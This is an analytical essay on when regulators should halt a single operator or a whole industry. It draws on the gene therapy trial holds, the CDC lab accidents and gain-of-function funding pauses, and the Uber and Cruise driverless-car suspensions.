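The MAX grounding lasted far longer, but its costs were easier to assign because Boeing had made the mistake and the airlines were its customers. Southwest, the largest MAX operator, estimated that the grounding reduced its operating income by more than $800 million in 2019. Boeing set aside over $8 billion for customer concessions. It also paid Alaska about $160 million after the door plug accident. Airlines could negotiate these payments with a company that wanted to keep selling them aircraft, so they needed lawsuits less, which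 Shavell considers an expensive way to compensate people.

Suppliers had less bargaining power. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the MAX's fuselage, announced 2,800 layoffs in January 2020 after Boeing suspended production. Like the boat crews in the Gulf, its workers could not end the halt sooner, because Boeing had to fix the faulty software.

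## Gene therapy trials in 2000 and 2003

Gene therapy gives a patient's cells a working copy of a faulty or missing gene, usually carried by an altered virus. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees human trials of these treatments and can stop a trial by placing it on "clinical hold". In January 2000 it stopped every gene therapy trial at one institute, much as the FAA had stopped ValuJet. In January 2003 it stopped every gene therapy trial that used a suspect technique, which was more like grounding a model of aircraft.

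### The hold on one institute

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a rare liver disorder that made it hard for his body to remove ammonia. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, and he died four days after treatment (MIT Technology Review, 2000). The researchers had used an adenovirus, a kind of virus that often causes colds, to carry the gene to his liver. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and his organs failed.

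The institute itself stopped Gelsinger's trial as soon as he died, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA*. FDA inspectors then spent seven weeks examining how the institute had run the trial, and listed 18 violations. According to *Experts debate FDA charges impact* (2000), in the university's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, these included enrolling at least one ineligible participant, documenting consent poorly, and not reporting the deaths of monkeys in earlier tests until after Gelsinger died.

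On 21 January 2000 the FDA put all eight of the institute's gene therapy studies, five of them active, on hold. It had inspected only one. In its letter to the institute, the FDA (2000) explained that the failures of oversight were serious enough to raise concerns about "similar deficiencies" in the others. The FDA was applying the information test within a single operator, and its inference was reasonable because the same institute was responsible for supervising all eight.

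The order did not cover adenovirus trials at other institutions, although the virus had killed Gelsinger. The researchers admitted that they should have told the FDA sooner about earlier patients' reactions, but insisted that the delay had not led to his death (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *Penn's gene therapy program suspended*, 2000). If they were right, the FDA had stopped the wrong trials, because other adenovirus trials were more likely to share the cause than the institute's other studies. But the reactions and the dead monkeys were warnings about the virus, and reporting them late left the FDA less chance to act on them. Bad oversight was probably part of the cause, as it was when the warning from Davis-Besse got lost.

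Late reporting was probably not limited to Pennsylvania. Mae-Wan Ho and Joe Cummins, in an article reprinted in Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003), write that an inquiry after the death found 652 serious adverse events that researchers had not reported. Ho and Cummins are hostile to gene therapy, but even a much smaller number would mean that late reporting was common. Regulators could fix that by demanding the missing reports, without stopping any trials.

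To restart, the institute had to submit a monitoring plan naming everyone responsible for oversight. It also had to review each study and either confirm that the investigators had followed the rules or list their violations. The institute replied in February, but in March the FDA rejected the reply completely and extended the hold indefinitely, according to BioCentury's *FDA blisters U Penn researchers* (2000).

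A year after the temporary hold began, the university planned to drop six of the eight trials and was asking to resume two. The provost, Robert Barchi, said that the scientific rationale for many of the trials had passed (The Daily Pennsylvanian's *IHGT seeks permission to restart 2 trials* (2001)). Other institutions suffered too, although the order did not bind them. Philip Noguchi, who ran the FDA's gene therapy division, said that far fewer people were volunteering for trials because the public did not know what to make of the death.

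### How the French treatment caused leukaemia

Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID) inherit a faulty gene that leaves them without working immune cells. Untreated, they die of infections, usually in their first year. The standard treatment is a bone marrow transplant, but many children have no well-matched donor.

Alain Fischer's team at the Necker Hospital in Paris took stem cells, which produce all the other blood cells, from the boys' bone marrow. They used a retrovirus to insert a working copy of the gene and then returned the cells to the boys. Nine of the 11 boys gained a working immune system, and many scientists regarded this as the first real success of gene therapy. One boy developed leukaemia in the summer of 2002 and a second did in December, each almost three years after his treatment.

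A retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's own chromosomes, at a place that nobody can choose in advance. It also carries genetic switches that keep its genes turned on, and these can turn on nearby genes. *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2003), from a meeting of outside experts who advise the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports evidence that this had happened. In both boys' leukaemia cells, the virus had landed in or just beside a gene called LMO-2, which is active in blood stem cells but should be off in mature T cells, the immune cells that became cancerous. The virus kept LMO-2 turned on, which helped the cells to multiply abnormally.

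Two leukaemias with the virus beside the same gene, LMO-2, were very unlikely to be a coincidence. Christof von Kalle, who analysed the boys' cells, estimated that one insertion in 100,000 would land close enough to LMO-2 to switch it on. A child who received 50 to 100 million altered cells would therefore have had 500 to 1,000 with the virus that close to the gene. Most of those cells must have been harmless, or every child would have fallen ill. A third boy had two insertions near LMO-2 and no sign of abnormal growth. A cell probably needs further mutations to become cancerous, and the second boy's leukaemia cells had an extra chromosome.

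The mechanism gave regulators reason to suspect any trial that put retroviruses into blood stem cells, whatever the disease. Every dose involved a great many insertions, LMO-2 was already active in the cells, and the altered cells could keep dividing in the body for years.

But X-SCID might have been a special case. Corrected cells in these boys grew much better than uncorrected ones, so nearly all their T cells carried the virus, and some researchers suspected that the inserted gene itself encouraged the cancer. If so, only the other X-SCID trials would have shared this risk.

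### From three trials to thirty

After the first leukaemia, the FDA stopped only the three American trials most like the French one, all for forms of SCID. Only one had begun treating patients. Noguchi said that in other gene therapy trials the potential benefits still seemed to outweigh the risks (Los Angeles Times (2002)). Germany's regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002), went further and paused all treatment with cells altered by retroviruses. It did so partly because of the French case and partly because the technique had caused leukaemia in mice in a German study.

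An FDA advisory panel concluded in October 2002 that it could not tell whether the treatment was riskier than the alternatives, as BioCentury's *Abstinence may not be safer* (2002) reported. The panel advised letting the three trials proceed if the researchers warned patients about leukaemia and monitored them for it.

Before any of the halted trials restarted, Fischer reported a second case of leukaemia. According to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Second Case of Leukaemia after Gene Therapy in France Interferes With Continuation* (2003), he told the German regulator on 20 December 2002, and it informed the lead investigators in Germany within a day. The FDA also learned of the case on 20 December. On 14 January 2003 it extended its hold to every trial that used retroviruses to insert genes into blood stem cells, adding about 27 trials to the original three. The 30 trials made up about 15%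 of US gene therapy trials and half of those that used retroviruses.

The FDA had found no leukaemia caused by gene therapy in any American retrovirus trial. This was weak reassurance, because the French boys had been well for nearly three years before they fell ill. Older trials had also got the new gene into fewer cells, and Helen Heslop of Baylor College of Medicine told the NIH committee in March that studies from the early and middle 1990s might have been safer for that reason (NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2003)).

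NIH's response was broader than the FDA's. It urged researchers to stop using retroviruses in any blood-forming or immune cell, because nobody had yet established which type of cell had turned cancerous. This was only advice, but Steven Rosenberg of the National Cancer Institute said that hospital ethics boards often treated such advice as a requirement. His institute's board put off considering a trial that involved mature T cells. Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania voluntarily stopped an HIV trial, even though no case of leukaemia had appeared in hundreds of patient-years with similarly altered T cells.

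### Narrowing the hold

When the NIH committee met on 10 February, two scientists told it that at least 85% of the cells the French boys had received were stem cells and that none were mature T cells. This greatly weakened the case for stopping trials like June's. The committee decided that leukaemia was a serious inherent risk of the French treatment, but that there was not enough evidence to stop other retrovirus trials. It recommended limiting gene therapy for X-SCID to children whose transplants had failed or who had no suitable donor.

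The FDA's panel met on 28 February and based its recommendations on how closely each trial resembled the French one. It wanted the X-SCID trials to stay on hold for 18 months to two years, except for children with no other option (Tufts Journal's *Gene therapy*). It proposed looser limits for a trial on ADA-SCID, a related immune disorder with a different faulty gene. It thought the other 27 trials could resume if researchers told participants about the new risk and monitored them for leukaemia (California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends ‘Severely Restricted’ Participation in Gene Therapy Trials*). Each would also need its own assessment of risks and benefits (Pink Sheet's *Stem Cell Retroviral Gene Therapy Trials May Proceed On Case-By-Case Basis*).

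German regulators also distinguished between trials. In February they allowed a study of altered donor lymphocytes to continue with a new consent form, and a rheumatoid arthritis study to continue with design changes. They restricted who could join an HIV trial. A trial for chronic granulomatous disease, another inherited immune disorder, stayed on hold.

The hold could narrow within weeks because Fischer reported both cases promptly, shared his data, and had stored samples that let other scientists find where the virus had inserted itself into the patients' DNA. He did this even though it stopped his own trial, at least for a time, and those of colleagues abroad. The Pennsylvania researchers had reported bad news late, and a year after their own hold they were still asking to resume two trials.

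### Six leukaemias in twenty patients

A third French boy had developed leukaemia by early 2005. The FDA again suspended the three American SCID trials. Its advisers again wanted to reserve X-SCID gene therapy for children with no reasonable alternative, but they backed resuming the ADA-SCID trial.

The later review *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches in Patients With X-Linked Severe Combined* counts six leukaemias among the 20 patients in the French trial and a similar London trial, five in Paris and one in London. One patient died of leukaemia, and 18 of the 20 survived. Another review, *Gene Therapies for Primary Immune Deficiencies*, counts ten patients in each trial, whereas the FDA had reported 11 in Paris.

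The split of five cases in Paris and one in London is weak evidence that something was wrong in Paris in particular. If the two trials were equally dangerous, six cases would split at least that unevenly about one time in seven. The London case also showed that the same accident could happen at another hospital, so regulators were right to treat Paris as a warning about the technique.

The six leukaemias support the decision to keep the X-SCID trials on hold in 2003, but the proposed length of the hold looks arbitrary. Daniel Salomon, who chaired the FDA panel, said he needed about two more years to judge the treatment's safety, roughly the time the first cancers had taken to appear. The leukaemias appeared between 2 and 14 years after treatment, so two years could not have shown how common they would be. A better restart condition would have been a safer virus. At the February meeting, Naomi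 Rosenberg of Tufts University had suggested ways to build one, such as replacing the viral switches with one that works only in a particular type of cell.

*A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* reports that treatment with the same type of virus was also followed by cancers in patients with two inherited immune disorders other than X-SCID, chronic granulomatous disease and Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome. The paper's own case was in a patient with ADA-SCID, although gene therapy for that disease has generally been safe.

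The cause was therefore shared by more trials than the NIH committee's recommendation implied, though the committee did not have this evidence in 2003. The FDA's January category, retroviruses in blood stem cells, now looks about right. The German decision to leave the granulomatous disease trial on hold also looks good in hindsight.

### What waiting cost patients

Idling a drilling rig costs money, but keeping a child out of an X-SCID trial could lead to the child's death. Under the rule in the first section, *c* therefore varied greatly between patients in the same trial. A child with no donor and no other treatment was likely to die within a year, whereas 18 of the 20 treated children survived. For that child, a halt would not be justified even if the cause were known to be shared and the chance of leukaemia were 30%. A child with a well-matched donor could have a transplant instead,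 so waiting would do little harm. The advisers were right to make exceptions for patients, which no regulator in the earlier cases had reason to do.

The "no alternative" criterion was hard to apply because all 11 Paris children had a potential half-matched donor. Results from such transplants were poor when the trial began but had improved by 2003. Under the NIH committee's rule, most of those children could have received gene therapy only after a half-matched transplant had failed.

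According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK gene therapy report published*, British advisers let the London trial proceed "with caution". The trial had treated five children by then and eventually treated ten. Stopping it permanently in 2003 would have spared about five children the risk of leukaemia, but each would have needed another effective treatment.

Cancer patients also had little to gain from waiting. Rosenberg, of the National Cancer Institute, told the NIH committee that people eligible for his melanoma trial typically lived less than a year, which is less time than the leukaemia took to develop. Richard Junghans of Harvard Medical School thought such patients should have the facts and be free to choose. Other speakers answered that consent does not make an unreasonable risk acceptable, and Junghans himself said that early-stage trials rarely help participants. The patients who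 could not enrol may have lost less than he implied, but stopping their trials gave them almost no protection from leukaemia, because they were unlikely to live long enough to get it.

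## The 2014 pathogen laboratory accidents and the research funding pause

Accidents at its own laboratories prompted the US government to pause funding for a group of virus experiments in October 2014. Nothing linked those experiments to the accidents, and the pause affected scientists at institutions that had played no part in them. The FDA's 2003 halt, by contrast, applied to trials that might share the mechanism behind the French leukaemias.

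### What went wrong

In June 2014 the bioterrorism laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, sent anthrax samples to less secure CDC laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. About a week later a scientist found signs that some might have survived, and the agency recommended antibiotics for 81 staff. Nobody fell ill. The CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, told a House subcommittee in his testimony, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, that the chance anyone had been exposed to live anthrax was at most "very small". He mainly blamed the lack of a written plan that senior staff had reviewed.

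The second accident had happened in March, when the CDC's influenza laboratory contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1, a much deadlier strain, and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. The receiving laboratory discovered the mistake in May and told the influenza laboratory, but Frieden did not learn of it until July. That month the government also disclosed that staff had found vials of smallpox virus, forgotten for decades, in a storage room on NIH's Maryland campus.

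Frieden also described older mistakes. In 2006, the same bioterrorism laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other laboratories, and another CDC laboratory had shipped live botulism bacteria. The agency had corrected each mistake separately, but he conceded that it had never dealt with the pattern.

### Stopping one agency

Frieden closed the bioterrorism laboratory on 16 June. The CDC also closed its influenza laboratory, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014). On 11 July Frieden banned any biological material from leaving the agency's other high-containment laboratories, those at the two highest biosafety levels.

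This was a single-operator halt, limited to the CDC. Two laboratories stopped work, while the rest could keep working but not send anything out. The evidence supported this arrangement well. Mistakes at several CDC laboratories over eight years were a good reason to suspect the others, and most of the known mistakes involved material sent from one laboratory to another. The halt also did the public little harm because, as AVMA reported, disease surveillance and diagnostic testing continued.

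Other laboratories also kill germs and ship the dead samples, so it is less obvious why suspicion should have been limited to the CDC. The CDC helps regulate those laboratories, and Frieden said its inspectors would put more emphasis on checking that they had reliable methods for killing germs. Like the NRC's instructions to reactor crews in 1979, this did not require anyone to stop work.

A working group led by a senior scientist with no connection to the incidents reviewed the laboratories one at a time, and each could be released from the ban once it qualified. Russ (2014), in *CDC resumes tuberculosis lab transfers halted after anthrax mishap*, reported that the clinical tuberculosis laboratory, which had processed more than 500 specimens the year before, was the first to qualify, on 24 July, after waiting 13 days. The weakness of this process was that the CDC was largely judging itself,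 although Department of Agriculture inspectors had spent two weeks investigating the anthrax incident and the CDC had appointed a panel of independent experts.

### Stopping experiments elsewhere

On 17 October the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a pause in new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists alter a germ so that it acquires a new or stronger ability. The pause had little to do with how the CDC handled its samples. Gain-of-function research is often harmless, and the pause covered only projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.

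NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and wrote to the scientists in charge, asking them to assess whether it applied. The U.S. Government (2014) said the number could change as those discussions went on. The government stopped the affected work that it funded through contracts, but asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily. A laboratory with a contract could therefore be ordered to stop an experiment that a laboratory with a grant was only asked to pause. The government also asked scientists with no federal funding to join the pause, but could not require them to.

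The pause did not cover testing of naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. It also did not cover routine influenza surveillance, computer modelling or work on isolated genes that could not produce an infectious virus. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by finding in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

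Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* described many researchers as surprised and unsure how to proceed. They had a fair complaint, because the pause covered three viruses but not anthrax, which had endangered the CDC's staff. Some laboratories could keep working with anthrax while others had to stop work on a virus that was not involved in that accident.

### Scope set by possible harm

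The government explained that the three viruses could cause a pandemic because they spread easily through the air. The accidents had led it to reassess whether the benefits of the riskiest experiments were worth the danger. In the earlier rule, this argument concerns *L*, the size of the loss, whereas the gene therapy hold depended on *q*, the chance of a shared cause.

Suppose two laboratories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of letting a germ escape. The first studies something like anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, and an escape would kill eight people. Valuing a life at $10 million, as in the 737 MAX example, the expected loss is $8,000 a month. An escape at the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills a million people, so the expected loss is $1 million a month. If closing either laboratory costs $100,000 a month, the first should stay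 open and the second should close. Even if the second were one-fifth as likely to let a germ escape, its expected loss would be $200,000 a month, and it should still close.

The accidents were evidence about the 1 in 10,000, not about *L*. Scientists had been arguing about H5N1 experiments since 2011, and the possible death toll was already central to that argument. If well-equipped government laboratories could lose track of which pathogens were alive and where they were, officials had reason to raise their estimate for every laboratory. Human error is a very general shared cause. It hardly matters where an accident would be small, but where an accident would be enormous it can decide between a single-operator and an industry-wide halt.

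The answer this reasoning gives depends almost entirely on guesses. If the chance that an escape starts a pandemic is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls to $10,000 a month and the second laboratory should open. Inspecting that laboratory would not settle which figure is right, so its owner can do little to earn a restart.

### The scientists' case and its critics

The case for the research involves the same enormous *L*. WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017) gives the example of H7N9, a bird flu known to have infected more than 1,500 people and killed 40% of them. It does not spread easily among humans, and biologists say they may need to alter such viruses to learn which genetic changes matter. That knowledge might help them recognise a dangerous strain in nature sooner, or have a vaccine or drug ready. Francis Collins,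 then NIH's director, said in a statement carried by Feedstuffs that the research was important for developing countermeasures to rapidly evolving germs.

A project that reduced the monthly chance of the million-death pandemic by one in ten million would be worth $1 million a month, exactly offsetting the hypothetical laboratory's risk. Both sides are therefore arguing about tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

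Critics doubt that the benefit is even that large. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Scientific American that the pause was "really excellent news". The government itself called the benefits "presumptive" and wanted to compare the experiments with safer ways of learning the same things. In *Headwinds and harm*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson challenges defenders to name one case in which making a virus more dangerous helped to produce a test, drug or vaccine. He strongly supports research on dangerous natural viruses, and says it let scientists reassure the public when a hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship.

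His challenge seems fair for a funder choosing how to spend money on pandemic preparation, because safer projects compete for the same money. It is weaker against basic research in general, whose contribution to any one vaccine is often hard to trace. But the burden of proof should be heavier when most of the people at risk are outside the laboratory and, unlike patients in a gene therapy trial, cannot consent.

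### Three years instead of one

Officials expected the pause to last less than a year. They allowed six months for an advisory board and a scientific conference to produce recommendations, then three more months to write a policy. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, 38 months after it began.

The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* explained that the moratorium would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy. Scientists could seek an exception or show that their work fell outside the definition, but improving their own safety would not end the pause. The tuberculosis laboratory had only to satisfy reviewers about its own procedures, while the virus researchers, like the deepwater drillers in late 2010, had to wait for the government.

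The new policy replaced the pause with individual reviews. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) tied the return of funding to an HHS framework for proposals involving germs that scientists had made more likely to cause a pandemic. After ordinary scientific review, a department-level group examines each proposal and can recommend refusing funding, changing the experiments or adding safeguards. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts involved in the discussions welcomed the framework, although some still wanted to know how researchers should publish risky findings responsibly.

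HHS has listed only three projects that went through this review, and the pause had covered two of them. NIH's first list had 18 projects, most of which presumably ended, received exceptions or fell outside the new definition. This might mean that the pause was broader than necessary or that the review was too narrow, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

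On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a second suspension in *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). He told officials to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until they had replaced a stricter oversight policy from the Biden administration, which they were to do within 120 days. That policy had been due to take effect on 6 May, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

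No particular laboratory accident prompted the order. Trump argued that COVID-19 had revealed the risk of poorly supervised research, although nobody has established whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. He also dropped the list of three viruses, and the suspension covered work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and could have significant consequences for society.

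A list of viruses is easy to apply but treats borderline cases arbitrarily. Defining scope by consequences avoids this, but somebody has to predict the result of each experiment. In 2014, NIH picked out 18 projects and wrote to their leaders. Two days after Trump's order, NIH used its *Implementation Update* to tell everyone it funded to look for dangerous research in their own work.

The government issued the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal funding for research that meets the definition. Research that might meet it can be funded after review by an independent body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects flagged under the earlier suspension paused until the agencies had published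 guidance and set up the review body, with 120 days allowed for the guidance. On that timetable, the projects will have been paused for about 18 months.

The ban applies only to federally funded research, and officials acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. A company can therefore still do this research with its own money.

The policy requires scientists whose work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition to stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who report it still lose the project, but those who fail to recognise and report it can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous.

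A violation by one scientist may count as a violation by the whole institution. This is the group penalty that Miceli discusses. It suits universities better than competing companies because a university can inspect its own laboratories, but it also gives the university a reason to turn away legitimate research that looks risky.

Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, defends the ban by saying the research "can significantly endanger American lives" (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reply that restricting carefully regulated work could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. The disagreement was much the same in 2014, and the first pause, which lasted 38 months, did little to resolve it.

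### One laboratory at Fort Detrick

Six days before Trump's order, HHS stopped work at a single laboratory, the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland. This high-containment NIH laboratory studies Ebola and other diseases. Schemmel (2025) reported in *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* that the halt followed repeated safety incidents. HHS called it a "safety stand-down". The office of Rep. Elfreth, a Maryland congresswoman, said it reportedly began with personnel problems among contract staff that compromised safety.

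A halt limited to one laboratory was reasonable on those facts, since trouble among one laboratory's contractors is weak evidence of how other laboratories handle Ebola. The halt's length is harder to defend. It appears to have stopped the laboratory's work for months, according to the Office of Sen. Van Hollen. In a March 2026 letter, more than ten months after the stand-down began, Sen. Van Hollen and other Maryland lawmakers were still asking about the laboratory's status and future, after NIH had restructured it (Office of Sen. Van Hollen, 2026). A halt that binds only one operator leaves few people to object, and Fort Detrick had no rivals under the same halt to press for a restart condition.

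## Driverless cars after the Uber and Cruise crashes

Driverless-car companies compete for the same cities and passengers, so stopping one affects the others, which was not the case when a laboratory at Fort Detrick was closed. Arizona stopped Uber's tests after one of the cars killed a woman in 2018. California stopped Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. Both times, rivals could keep driving. When a robotaxi fleet failed in China in 2026, regulators there reportedly held back the whole industry.

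### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and each time it changed the label it ignored her earlier positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It therefore never detected that she was walking into the car's path.

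The software registered 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false. By then braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

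Uber had removed safeguards that might have saved the woman. It had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking because Volvo's radar and its own might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

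Uber had a camera pointed at its operators and could have checked whether they were paying attention, but its managers rarely looked at the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so there were probably others they missed.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction and that Uber's poor safety culture led to several contributing failures. It also blamed the pedestrian, who was probably impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation, which did not oversee testing sufficiently.

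### Arizona's halt

Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the crash. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended its testing a week later, which meant that Uber, though it had already stopped, could no longer decide for itself when to return to Arizona. Ducey called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first, according to the public broadcaster AZPM. He had welcomed driverless-car companies to the state with few rules, and less than three weeks before the crash he had authorised tests with nobody in the car.

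The suspension covered only Uber. Fortune (2018) reported that Intel, Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo were also testing around Phoenix.

A few other companies paused voluntarily. Toyota stopped its fully automated tests on American public roads, saying the crash might affect its test drivers emotionally. Nvidia, which supplied Uber with chips, paused to see what it could learn. The start-up nuTonomy stopped briefly in Boston at the city's request. Only Nvidia's reason for pausing had much to do with a shared cause. Waymo kept going, and its chief executive said he was confident its cars could have handled the situation.

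The software's trouble with jaywalkers was specific to Uber, which was a good reason to halt only Uber. But the NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Any company with one person in the car faced the same risk. A halt on all cars with a single operator would have addressed this part of the cause, and a company could have resumed driving by adding a second person or a system that detects when the operator looks away.

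Arizona was in no position to order an industry-wide halt because it did not know how the other companies tested. Its oversight committee had met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. State officials told NTSB investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies. Arizona was worse off than the FAA in 1979, which did not know which airlines used forklifts but could order inspections of every DC-10. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, other companies could still legally test in Arizona just as Uber had on the night of the crash.

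Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, addressed the industry-wide problem without halting any company's tests. In July 2018 it published guidance that asked companies to explain how they would train operators and keep them alert. To test above 25 mph, a company needed a second person in the car or extra training for a lone operator. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced these terms. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving it.

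Uber resumed road tests in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash, with a Pennsylvania permit. Its cars drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car, Volvo's automatic braking switched on and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber's own simulation of the crash with newer software found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided the collision. The simulation was not independent, but Uber's changes did address the faults the NTSB had found. Two years later Uber sold its self-driving business to Aurora, a rival.

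### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her 20 feet, according to Gioino's *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (2026), an article in Fortune's Chinese edition.

Cruise was not to blame for the first collision, and few human drivers could have avoided the second. Cruise was responsible for the dragging, but did not make clear that it had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video.

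In January 2024, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate reported that staff had meant to play regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection had disrupted it and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof of intent to deceive. This does not explain why Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that the report was false.

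California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited an unreasonable risk to public safety and set no end date. According to a Reuters report in Times of San Diego, the DMV's grounds were that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver (IoT World Today, *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*).

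Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. Like Uber's halt, this one covered more places than the state's, since a state can only bar cars from its own roads. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

San Francisco wanted a broader response. On the day of the suspension, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated the city's call for the state's other regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to reverse the unlimited expansion of driverless cars. A reversal would have held back Waymo too. But the evidence so far was about how Cruise's software behaved after a collision and how honest its staff had been. The DMV could have asked Waymo what its cars would do with a person trapped underneath and had an answer within days.

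Cruise never restarted its driverless service. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. It put cars with human drivers back on the road in 2024, but that December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the service and an increasingly competitive market.

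### Did the halts reward safer rivals?

Waymo kept expanding after Cruise's suspension. It reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 100,000 that August, 200,000 in February 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026.

Cruise's absence explains only part of Waymo's growth. Waymo was still growing quickly more than two years after the suspension, long after it could have picked up one rival's customers, so most of the growth must have come from adding cars and cities. GM might also have stopped funding Cruise even without the halt. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022, though no regulator had stopped it. Still, Cruise had no driverless service for more than 13 months while its main competitor expanded, which can only have made GM's decision to stop funding it easier.

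A single crash does not settle whether the reward went to a safer company. Suppose the four companies testing around Phoenix in 2018 had been equally dangerous and had driven equally far. Each would have had a one in four chance of being the first to have a fatal crash, and halting that company would have rewarded the other three for good luck. The NTSB's findings about phones, brakes and cameras are much better evidence that Uber was unusually careless, but they came out long after Ducey's order. Arizona had no information about the other companies to compare Uber with.

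California was better placed because companies needed its permission to test and had to report crashes, with stricter conditions for cars without a driver. The DMV therefore had some basis for letting Waymo continue. But the state also made companies report each year how often their software had handed control back to a human. The NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk, who criticized this rule in 2019. A company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving in situations where a more cautious company would have it hand back control. If a regulator relies on such figures, halting only one operator may favour the rival that looks safest.

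### Did they teach companies to say less?

Halting the company that had the accident might discourage others from reporting theirs, as Shavell's Oilco example suggested. The DMV punished Cruise partly for not disclosing enough, which might encourage reporting, but the two grounds for the suspension are hard to separate. The DMV let Cruise keep operating after the crash and stopped it only after learning about the dragging, which was both a new safety problem and evidence that Cruise had left something out. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, the DMV might have suspended it three weeks sooner. Another company reading the order could not tell how much lighter the penalty would have been if Cruise had disclosed the dragging.

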